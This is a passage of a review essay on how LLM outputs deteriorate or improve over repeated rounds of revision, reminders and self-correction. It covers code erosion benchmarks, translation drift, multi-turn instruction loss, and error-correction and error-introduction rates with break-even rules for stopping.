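*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of deterioration. It gave coding agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own code from the stage before, but not the earlier conversation. A poor early design therefore remained unless the agent rewrote it.

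They used two measures of code quality, both separate from whether the program works:

- *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function's weight is the number of independent paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Functions with more than 10 paths count as complicated. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, they also weigh 200 in total, and erosion is 50%.
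- *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Some of this is normal for growing software, since erosion also rose in 53% of the 473 human-maintained Python projects that Orlanski and colleagues used for comparison. But the agents' code was about twice as eroded on average, and its erosion grew about five times as fast per stage as the human projects' did per sampled change. The fivefold figure is rough because a stage and a sampled change are not equal amounts of work.

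The share of stages at which agents passed all tests of the main features also fell, from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. Later requirements may be harder, so this drop is weaker evidence of accumulating errors than the quality measures are.

Better instructions reduced the amount of bad code more than they slowed its growth. When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but code still tended to deteriorate from stage to stage. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first and last stages. The prompt also reduced the share of stages at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

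Newer models are not clearly better on this benchmark. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, at a very high reasoning setting, passed every test at 16.3% of stages, with erosion of 0.56 and verbosity of 0.16. Claude Fable 5.1 did so at 13.3%, with erosion of 0.47 and verbosity of 0.24. GPT-5.5's verbosity was 0.32, so the newer models write less redundant code, but erosion has hardly changed. These are average levels, so we can't tell from them whether the newer models' code deteriorates more slowly.

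### Which tasks show growth

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found almost no growth in errors in a simpler task. A model received a message containing twelve facts and restated it in full, and the next copy of the model saw only that restatement. After six restatements by a strong commercial model, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable in each of five message formats. Most of the loss came in the first restatement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% of the facts survived, depending on the format.

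Zeng also replaced one name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains. Three restatements later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of cases, but the other eleven facts showed no detectable extra errors. An error can therefore persist in most chains without spreading to other facts. If the model also adds few new errors, as the strong model did, the total stays low even when the propagation factor is close to 1.

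In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept an accurate count when they only had to add 1 each time and write down the result. The running total gives a model many more chances to make a mistake because it has to look up a number and add two digits in every round.

Errors are most likely to grow when each round transforms a lot of material and later rounds build on the result. Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and classifying whole documents caused more damage than local changes. The type of material matters less than what the model has to do with it. Python code stayed almost intact when models had to restore it, but deteriorated when they had to keep adding features.

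The content of a 150-word summary should be fairly safe by this standard, since GPT-5.4 still scored 91.4 after twenty interactions with documents of about 1,000 tokens. The same may not be true of its format and tone, because DELEGATE-52 restates the task in each session, while the flood summary's original instructions get further back in the conversation with every round. Dongre and colleagues found that this kind of drift can level off without any intervention.

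## Do reminders and specific instructions keep later rounds on target?

Reminders usually help, but the measured gains are modest. In the best test, repeating earlier instructions recovered a fifth to a half of the performance models lost when given instructions one at a time. Specific instructions tend to produce the changes they ask for, but those changes can move a draft away from the original goal.

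Dongre and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for reminders, arguing that drift settles at a stable level by itself and that reminders lower this level. Their experiments show a benefit, but the theory they use to explain it has serious problems.

### Distance from GPT-4.1

Dongre and colleagues measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tested model's next-word probabilities from those of GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the tested model's probability for a word to GPT-4.1's, averaged over all possible next words and weighted by the tested model's probabilities. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities.

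Suppose the tested model gives two words a probability of 50% each. If GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If GPT-4.1 gives the second word only one chance in a million, the divergence is 6.2. So a few words that are very unlikely under GPT-4.1 can account for most of the divergence.

Divergence is measured against GPT-4.1, which is only a stand-in for the user's goal. A model that kept to the goal better than GPT-4.1 would still have a positive divergence, and one that reproduced all of GPT-4.1's mistakes would have zero divergence. Partly for this reason, Dongre and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model judge how well each reply fitted the goal.

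They ran two experiments. The first was the rewriting task, which is like the flood summary and has eight turns, with reminders at turns 3 and 6. Its later requests contradict the original requirements, so a model that follows the latest request counts as drifting. A reminder therefore also indicates which instruction takes priority. However, a real user who asks for a chattier tone may have changed their mind.

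The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customer, who has a fixed goal such as exchanging a keyboard. Without reminders, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band. With reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6–12%, depending on the model. The judge's average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

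That is a useful gain for two short messages. For most models, divergence fell immediately after a reminder, though drift then resumed in some cases. Dongre and colleagues compared only runs with and without reminders, so any interruption at those turns might have produced some of the gain.

### A restoring force or just noise?

To explain these results, Dongre and colleagues propose a recurrence for the divergence D at turn t:

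Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise no larger than ε, and δ is the amount by which a reminder lowers the divergence. They suggest that g acts as a restoring force. When D is high, g is negative and lowers D towards an equilibrium D*, where the expected change is zero.

Xu and colleagues' recursion fits this form if it holds as an equality. Setting g(D) = f − (1 − γ)D gives f + γD, with an equilibrium of f/(1−γ). But in their theory an intervention lowers the propagation factor γ, whereas here it subtracts a fixed amount and leaves γ unchanged.

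Dongre and colleagues then state a bound on the distance from equilibrium:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

where λ is between 0 and 1 and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. They say that reminders lower the equilibrium when δ̄ is larger than ε. But in exactly that case the last term is negative, and the term before it shrinks towards zero, so the right-hand side eventually becomes negative too. With λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the bound ends up requiring a distance of at most −2, which is impossible.

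A reminder moves D* itself, so it is a mistake to treat it as reducing the distance from D*. If g is linear and every turn has a reminder of strength δ, the equilibrium falls by δ/(1 − λ), and in the long run the divergence stays within ε/(1 − λ) of the new equilibrium. In the example, reminders lower the centre of the band by 4 and leave its half-width at 2. Any positive δ has some effect, so δ̄ does not need to exceed ε.

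This correction rescues the idea but not the evidence for it. To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the change in divergence at each turn to its current level. They read a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. The slope plus 1 is an estimate of the propagation factor, shown here for all six of their fits:

| Model | Reminders? | Slope | Implied propagation factor | Estimated equilibrium |
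|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

A negative slope appears in any series that varies around a constant average. If each turn's divergence were an independent random draw, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the slope would average −1. Both slopes for LLaMA-3.1-70B are very close to −1. Taken at face value, they mean that almost no error carries over from one turn to the next, so there is no accumulation for a reminder to stop.

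The slopes are also biased downwards because the series are short. Eight turns give only seven changes, and by a common approximation, a true propagation factor of 0.9 would then be estimated at about 0.4 on average. A process that accumulates a lot of error could therefore appear to have a strong restoring force.

Dongre and colleagues highlight that the equilibrium for LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. These values must come from the rewriting task, since divergences in τ-bench averaged between 5 and 7. But with a propagation factor of −1.44, any departure from 17.6 would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the process would never settle there. The theory requires a factor between 0 and 1, and only one of the six fits has one.

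With reminders, the equilibrium divergence rose for LLaMA-3.1-70B, although Dongre and colleagues describe a consistent fall. It did fall for GPT-4.1, but that result compares GPT-4.1 with itself, so the divergence should be zero. Dongre and colleagues report that divergence as below 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in the fits. The differences between the equilibria are therefore weak evidence about reminders, and the judge's scores are better evidence.

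Drift can also level off at a point where the instruction no longer has any effect. *DIAL* (2026) tested whether a model would keep working a given concept into its answers over ten successive requests. When only the first request mentioned the concept, the model's score had fallen by the tenth turn to about that of a model never given the instruction. A reminder can help most in a case like this, where the goal is simple and the model has stopped acting on it.

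### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Users often reveal what they want gradually, so an early draft can miss requirements they haven't stated yet. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affected 15 models. Two of these researchers later built DELEGATE-52, the document-corruption test described in the previous section.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries, mathematics and summaries, and split each into pieces. One mathematical problem asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and each later message reveals at most one more fact.

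Performance fell by 39% on average when the instruction was split across messages instead of given all at once. Putting the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original performance, so cutting up the text was not the main cause. The drop appeared even with only two pieces. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others.

Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but whether they did in a given conversation depended much more on chance.

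Laban and colleagues then tested two ways of repeating the user's earlier messages. *Recap* adds one last turn that restates everything, and *Snowball* restates everything so far at every turn. Neither adds new information, so both are reminders. They tried these with two models on four of the tasks:

| Model | Full instruction | Same pieces in one message | One piece per turn | With Recap | With Snowball |
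|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while Snowball recovered 31% and 18%, respectively. Laban and colleagues say that Snowball recovers 15–20%, but in their figures that is true only for GPT-4o.

Recap also gives the model an extra attempt after it has all the information, which probably explains part of its advantage over Snowball. Recap is less practical than Snowball because a system usually doesn't know which turn will be last.

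With the reminder in Recap's final turn, the model has every requirement in its input, but it still scores 14 to 18 points lower than when it receives them all in one message. The main difference is that the Recap input also contains the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

Several other findings suggest that those early answers cause much of the drop in performance. On code and mathematics, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Harder problems might prompt different behaviour, so the gap may not be entirely causal. Answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from a full instruction. Models seem to keep parts of their early guesses after the user has supplied the real requirement. Snowball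 can't prevent this, because it can't repeat in turn 2 a requirement that the user first mentions in turn 5.

Some of the loss looks like a failure of attention, which reminders should help with. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8% were to documents from turn 2 or turn 3. The models also often exceeded a 300-word limit in these conversations, though they largely respected it when they received everything at once. This suggests repeating the length limit in later rounds of the flood summary.

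Translation showed no such drop. When each turn added two more German sentences, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated the document at least as well as when they received it whole. New sentences didn't change how the model should translate the earlier ones, so it didn't have to undo wrong guesses from earlier turns.

A reminder can also hurt results when another part of the system uses it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) repeated the Recap and Snowball tests with models that searched a collection of documents before answering. Both methods usually helped, but Snowball did worse than no repetition when the system used the user's latest message as the query for BM25, a keyword search method. Repeating every earlier requirement probably made the query less focused.

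The 39% drop is for models from 2025 and earlier. *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed most of the gap in five small models by training them to respond to gradual instructions as they already did to a full instruction. Developers may therefore be able to train models to do much of what now requires reminders.

### A hundred rounds of translation

In the experiments so far, the goal or the original material stayed in the conversation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied what happens when a model has only its latest version of a text. Starting with a short English document, a model translated the latest version into another language and back in each of 100 rounds. A second model split each new version into single facts and checked what share of them agreed with the original.

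In one original news item, a court fined a lorry driver after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus received the fine. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for hitting a rock, and the story included an explosion.

The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. On news articles, accuracy fell about five times as fast when the text passed through Thai as when it passed through French. Accuracy also fell heavily when each round used several languages and models. With four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the facts in the text still agreed with the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. The decline had levelled off by then only because almost no accurate facts were left.

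Mohamed and colleagues tested two remedies, each on 30 news articles with Llama-3.1-8B. The first was a stricter prompt. The simplest prompt only asked for a translation, the standard one asked the model to preserve all the meaning, and the strictest also told it not to add, omit or change any detail. Stricter prompts kept the text closer to the facts in the original.

The second remedy was to lower the temperature, which makes the wording less random. At a temperature of 1, accuracy fell throughout. Close to 0, it fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. This test used French, the easiest of the six languages, so the same setting might not stop the losses when text is translated through Thai. A text can also stop changing because it has reached wording that the model tends to produce, whether or not that wording is accurate.

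Neither remedy can restore a fact lost in an earlier round. A model that follows the strict prompt preserves everything in the text it receives, so if that text mentions a bus, the translation will too, even if the bus is an earlier error. In the recursion, the prompt reduces the fresh error in each round but not the inherited error. Zeng's test with twelve facts showed that stronger models lose much less per round, so a strict prompt probably has less loss to prevent in them.

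### "Improve it" against "make it faster"

Many users just ask for something better, without sending a reminder or a list of requirements. In *Another Turn, Better Output*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) compared such vague requests with specific ones over 12 turns, using four models and 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. The vague requests were to improve the draft, make it better or refine it. The specific ones named a direction, such as a more novel or more practical idea, or faster or more readable code.

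From turn 2 on, the model received only its own last output and the request, not the original task. The experiment was therefore a severe test of what happens without reminders, but it included no comparison in which the model continued to see the task.

In coding tasks, the first few turns decided the outcome. In one condition, 90% of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions passed the tests at the start, but pass rates often fell to near zero by turn 4. This doesn't show that repeated revision ruins code in general, because a programmer who saw only the last version, with no description of what it had to do, might also break it while trying to improve it. Vague requests did produce more bloat, with Claude's code reaching 24 to 44 times its original length by turn 12, compared with 10 to 14 times for specific requests.

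Specific requests did not guarantee good results. When every request was for faster code, a judge model's rating of how well Claude's code suited the size of the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10.

The same problem was clearer in idea generation. When asked repeatedly for more novelty, Claude turned a proposal for small sensors that follow ocean currents into one for quantum-entangled organisms by turn 3. The judge's score for originality rose from 6 to 9, but its score for feasibility fell from 5 to 1, even though the original task had asked for both. Requests for practicality instead brought Claude's ideas to near-perfect feasibility scores by turn 8. In both cases the model moved towards the quality named in the request, so the request also has to mention everything that should stay the same.

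The most surprising result was in mathematics, where asking the model to explain each step in more detail raised accuracy to 76% for Claude and 82% for Llama-3.1-8B by turn 12. With the vague requests, Llama ended at 44% or less. Detailed explanation plausibly helps somewhat, because writing out a step can expose a mistake in it.

The size of the gain is hard to believe, though. The problems were very difficult, and Llama solved only 6.9% of them at turn 1, averaged over all the requests. A small model should not end up ahead of Claude on such problems. A Gemini model that was given the correct answer graded all 12 attempts together, and it may have been too generous to long, detailed explanations.

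A vague request can also make a model abandon a correct answer. On one problem, Claude gave the wrong answer for two turns, the right one for four, and then the original wrong one for the last six. The request to improve the solution was the same each time and gave no reason to change the answer.

### When a reminder is enough

A reminder works best when someone can state the goal and the model has stopped taking it into account. In later rounds, this can happen with the flood summary's three bullets, word limit and formal tone, all of which one sentence can restate.

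The timing of reminders also matters. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes agents that note a requirement early in a task and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug. It argues that a system has to decide when to bring up a requirement, not just store it. For the flood summary, the best time would be just before a request that threatens a requirement, such as the request for repair costs. Dongre and colleagues put their reminders at fixed turns, so their results may understate how much well-timed reminders can help.

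But models often break rules they can still restate. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with strict requirements, pressed them over several turns to improve their proposals, and also asked them to restate the requirements. For most models, more than half of the runs under pressure broke a requirement the model had restated correctly. The exact rates depended on which model judged the proposals, but both judges found that pressure lowered adherence.

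This limits what reminders can achieve, but a reminder just before the rewrite could still help. A model may overlook requirements while improving a proposal, even if a question about them would direct its attention to them. If a requirement conflicts with the user's current request, repeating it may not be enough, and the user may have to say which takes priority.

A reminder also can't supply anything that the original goal didn't contain. Restating the format won't restore a repair cost that an earlier round dropped or show that the figure in the second bullet is wrong. Either the model or an outside source has to identify such errors.

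## When does another round raise accuracy, and where does it level off?

Another round raises accuracy when it fixes more answers than it breaks. That gets harder as accuracy rises, because fewer wrong answers remain to fix and more right ones can be broken. If each round fixes a constant share of the wrong answers and breaks a constant share of the right ones, accuracy levels off at a value that depends only on those two shares.

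Testing this account only requires counting right and wrong answers before and after each round, which is much easier than testing Xu and colleagues' theorem. The account suits tasks with a single right answer better than it suits the flood summary.

### Two rates

The *error correction rate* (ECR) is the probability that a round corrects a wrong answer, and the *error introduction rate* (EIR) is the probability that it makes a right answer wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced equivalent measures in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where the "critique score" is the ECR and the "confidence level" is 1 − EIR. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, the same group used these measures to predict accuracy over many rounds.

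Let Aₜ be the accuracy after t rounds of revision. The right answers after the next round are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

Aₜ₊₁ = (1 − EIR) × Aₜ + ECR × (1 − Aₜ)

Accuracy stops changing when the losses, EIR × A, equal the gains, ECR × (1 − A). This happens at

A* = ECR / (ECR + EIR)

Subtracting A* from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance from A* by 1 − ECR − EIR. After t rounds, then,

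Aₜ = A* − (1 − ECR − EIR)ᵗ × (A* − A₀)

Suppose each round corrects an average of 20% of wrong answers (ECR = 0.20) and spoils 5% of right ones (EIR = 0.05). Accuracy then levels off at A* = 80%, and each round shrinks the gap between current accuracy and A* by a quarter. A model that starts with 60 right answers out of 100 gains 8 and loses 3 in the first round, so it rises to 65%, and it reaches 75.3% after five rounds. A model that starts with 90 right answers gains 2 and loses 4.5, so it falls to 87.5% after one round and 82.4% after five.

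A*, which Yang and colleagues call an upper bound, is one only for a model whose accuracy starts below it. If a model starts above A*, its accuracy falls with every round.

The same equation written for the error rate, E = 1 − A, is

Eₜ₊₁ = EIR + (1 − ECR − EIR) × Eₜ

This is the recursion from the error-propagation theorem, now written as an equality. The fresh error is the EIR, and the propagation factor is 1 − ECR − EIR, or 0.75 in the example. Because the EIR appears in both, the propagation factor is a poor guide by itself. If a better prompt cuts the EIR from 0.05 to 0.01, the propagation factor rises from 0.75 to 0.79, but the accuracy ceiling also rises, from 80% to 95%.

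The propagation factor is zero when ECR and EIR add up to 1. The chance of a right answer is then the same whether the previous answer was right or wrong. When the two rates add up to more than 1, the factor is negative, and accuracy alternates above and below A*. In the extreme case, a model that reverses its answer to a yes-or-no question every round has an ECR and an EIR of 1, and its accuracy alternates between, say, 60% and 40% indefinitely.

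### The break-even point

A round helps if its gains exceed its losses, so ECR × (1 − A) must be larger than EIR × A. Rearranged, the rule is to run another round only if

ECR / EIR > A / (1 − A)

In the example the left side is 4, so another round raises accuracy only while accuracy is below 80%. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived this rule independently. Reitich points out that the requirement rises steeply, from an ECR more than 3 times the EIR at 75% accuracy to more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a model that changes more than 5.3% of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it fixes every wrong answer.

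Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that a model with 66% accuracy corrected 26.8% of its errors, while one with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. At those rates, the weaker model would break even if it changed almost 14% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the stronger model if it changed only about 1%. Two models can't establish a trend, but it's plausible that a stronger model makes its errors on harder problems.

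The rule always holds for the answers used to measure the rates, because there it is just arithmetic. It is a prediction only when someone applies the rates to new questions or later rounds.

Accuracy alone also isn't enough to work out how often a model fixes wrong answers or spoils right ones. Reitich gives the example of a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. It must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and fixed anywhere from none to all of the 9 wrong ones, so its ECR, the share of wrong answers it fixed, could be anything from 0 to 100%.

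### Five rounds of asking again

Yang and colleagues tested their formula with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and Llama3-8B, on eight datasets covering mathematics, code, following instructions and general knowledge. Each revision prompt asked the question again, with the model's last answer in context. They measured accuracy, ECR and EIR in a single round, used these to calculate the rest of the accuracy curve, and compared the curve with the accuracy measured over five actual rounds.

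The predicted curves were close to the measured ones, and accuracy approached the predicted ceiling without passing it. This is good evidence that results from one round can be used to predict the next few, at least for simple prompts and models of that generation. However, five rounds is a short test, and when the propagation factor is small, almost all the change comes in the first round or two, leaving little to predict.

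They also set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy by choosing which right and wrong answers it would revise. The model ended at the same accuracy whether it started at 0%, 100% or one of four levels in between, so better first answers gave only a temporary advantage.

In another test, they stopped revising an answer as soon as it was right. This simulates a perfect verifier and makes the EIR zero. The formula then becomes

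Aₜ = 1 − (1 − ECR)ᵗ × (1 − A₀)

which tends to 100%. With an ECR of 0.20 and a start at 60%, accuracy would reach 87% after five rounds instead of 75%. In the experiment, the measured curves again followed the predicted ones, and accuracy rose above the ceiling for ordinary self-correction. The gain comes entirely from protecting right answers, since the model is no better at fixing wrong ones. The experimenters used the answer key to do this, which a real user doesn't have.

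### Is there a line at 0.5%?

Liu and Meng tested seven models on three datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of inference). They report that an EIR of about 0.5% separated helpful from harmful self-correction. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed the same. According to their summary, GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy, but that would make eight models in total, not seven.

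With a revised prompt that required the model to verify its answer before changing it, GPT-4o-mini's EIR fell from 2% to 0%, and its accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. A round with an EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds.

This is strong evidence that a prompt can stop the model from breaking right answers, because only the prompt changed. It is much weaker evidence that self-correction is useful. A gain of 0.2 points with no right answers broken means the model also fixed almost no wrong ones, and the simplest explanation is that the new prompt made it leave nearly all its answers unchanged. Liu and Meng similarly argue that prompts can lower the EIR, but that a real gain needs a higher ECR, which probably takes training.

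The 0.5% EIR threshold doesn't generalise. Another round raises accuracy only if EIR is below ECR × (1 − A)/A, where A is the current accuracy. With an ECR of 10%, that limit is 0.53% at 95% accuracy but 6.7% at 60%. A threshold near 0.5% is therefore about what the break-even rule implies for strong models on easy datasets.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to check this. The researchers let five models revise their answers once and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The tasks included finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, hard reasoning problems from BBEH, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. The ECR, EIR and A* below follow from their counts, and all figures are percentages.

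| Model and task | Accuracy before | ECR | EIR | Accuracy after | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6 | 50 | 6 | 65.0 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logical formulas | 78.6 | 68 | 0.5 | 92.7 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH, open answers | 35.3 | 22 | 7 | 47.0 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0 | 25 | 3.5 | 85.1 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 | 20 | 38 | 34.5 | 34 |
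| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE, multiple choice | 13.5 | 17 | 63 | 20.0 | 22 |

In four of these six cases, accuracy rose despite an EIR far above 0.5%, though Gemini's gain was too small to rule out chance. The most extreme case is DeepSeek on HLE, which changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 6.5 points because it had so few right answers to begin with.

That gain is not very impressive, however, because DeepSeek's ECR and EIR are not far from those of random guessing. Guessing among five options gives 20% accuracy, an ECR of 20% and an EIR of 80%. DeepSeek's first answers were less accurate than that, so replacing most of them with something close to a guess raised the score. Accuracy can therefore rise even when the model hasn't detected its errors.

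### Questions are not equally hard

The formula for a whole dataset treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be fixed. Suppose instead that a model has 100 wrong answers, and that each round has a 40% chance of fixing each of the easier 50 but can never fix the other 50. The average ECR is 20% in the first round. That round removes 20 of the easier errors, so the next one fixes only 12 of the remaining 80, or 15%, and the one after that about 11%. The average ECR keeps falling even though no question has become harder, and accuracy would never reach 100% even with a perfect verifier.

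*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports gains that shrank over repeated attempts. Agents had solved about 62% of image tasks after the first attempt, 70% after the second, 75% after the third and 79% after the fifth. They solved 21% of the remaining tasks on the second attempt, 17% on the third, and about 8% on each of the fourth and fifth. If they had kept solving 21% each time, they would have reached 85% by the fifth. The paper attributes the slowdown to agents repeating earlier plans with small changes. The same slowdown would occur if some tasks were harder than others and the agents solved the easier ones first, and the totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

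Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, applied the two-state model to each question separately. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 80 rounds on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. In every round the model checked its solution and then rewrote it, whatever the check found. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

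Individual problems behaved very differently. Among five hard ones, two quickly reached a high level of accuracy, two quickly levelled off with many answers still wrong, and one improved very slowly. Accuracy on the whole set is an average of such curves, so a single pair of rates can describe it only roughly.

In the test, Llama3-8B reached the same accuracy from any starting point, which supports the idea that each question's rates stay constant from round to round. It doesn't show that the rates are the same for every question. If accuracy on each question approaches its own ceiling from any starting point, average accuracy also approaches a fixed level, even when the rates differ between questions.

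This matters most for forecasts when the mix of questions changes. Reitich generated arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity and had Mistral solve each one, then solve it again after seeing a worked solution by Llama 3.2. The same calculation applies here, although this isn't self-refinement. Average rates from one sample predicted accuracy on another with the same mix to within 0.8 points. For samples at a single level of complexity, the typical error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

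In program repair, too, whether a model fixes a faulty program seems to depend overwhelmingly on the task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found this in a comparison of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four programming benchmarks.

The rates also vary with the setup, even for the same model, so an EIR measured with one prompt or kind of input can be far off for another. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also received material written by Mistral.

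### What "right or wrong" leaves out

The two-state model ignores older drafts, which fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the language model was given only the question and its last answer. But the two-state model also treats all wrong answers alike, and a solution with one arithmetic slip should be easier to fix than one with the wrong approach.

Reitich tested how much this matters with a chain of two different steps. Mistral saw Llama's solution and answered again, then Qwen 2.5 checked the new answer and corrected it if necessary. If only the correctness of the middle answer mattered, multiplying the rates of the two steps would give the rates for the whole chain. This prediction was accurate on average, but in one group of problems a probability was off by 13 percentage points.

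A model can also change a wrong answer into a different wrong answer, which the two-state model counts as no change. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that this is common in self-correction and debate with five models. In each of 14 sets of runs, 53% to 94% of changed answers ended up wrong. So a low ECR doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to notice a problem. If it changes 40% of its wrong answers and a quarter of the new ones are right, the ECR is only 10%.

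Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. In one debate, a small Llama model's accuracy fell from 42% to 33%, even though about 6% of its changes corrected wrong answers. More than 6% of its changes must then have replaced right answers with wrong ones, unless much of the loss came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

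A vote can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong, if the wrong answers differ enough from one another. Liu and colleagues ran 64 copies of each AIME problem and took the most common answer. Suppose the EIR is higher than the ECR, so that only 30% of the copies end up right. If the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each of those gets 7%, and the right answer still wins. Liu and colleagues observed this on some very hard problems. Their method solved five of the nine problems that the model had failed to solve by a vote among 128 single attempts. It used a lot of compute, about 10 million tokens for one of those problems.

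### Rules for stopping

The break-even rule can prevent large losses when the rates come from similar questions. Reitich reversed the roles in the arithmetic experiment, so that Llama 3.2 saw Mistral's solutions. Rates from two samples predicted a loss on the third at every level of complexity. Acting on these predictions meant keeping Llama's own answers, which were 84.9% accurate on average, instead of the new ones, which were 64.9% accurate.

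But the rule gives one decision for a whole group of questions. Someone with a single answer wants to know whether that answer is likely to be wrong. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, tried to build a stopping rule of this kind for GPT-4. Their system gives each draft an error score that combines three signals: how much five separate solutions disagree, how confident the model says it is in each step, and whether each step follows from the one before. The system then acts on changes in the score:

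- It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05, or after three rounds.
- If the score rises by more than 0.1, it goes back to the previous draft.
- If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, it picks the draft with the lowest score.

On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 58.4% without correction to 79.8% with it, compared with 73.6% for the best rival method. Removing the stopping rule lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and removing the option to return to earlier drafts lowered it by 2.7.

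In the published figures, the system corrected 68.7% of the initially wrong answers, which alone would have raised accuracy by 28.6 points. Accuracy rose by only 21.4 points, so the system must have lost about 7 points by changing right answers to wrong ones, which is 12% of the answers that were initially right. The same calculation for the best rival gives a loss of about 9 points. So roughly two thirds of the system's 6.2-point advantage came from correcting more wrong answers, and one third came from changing fewer right ones.

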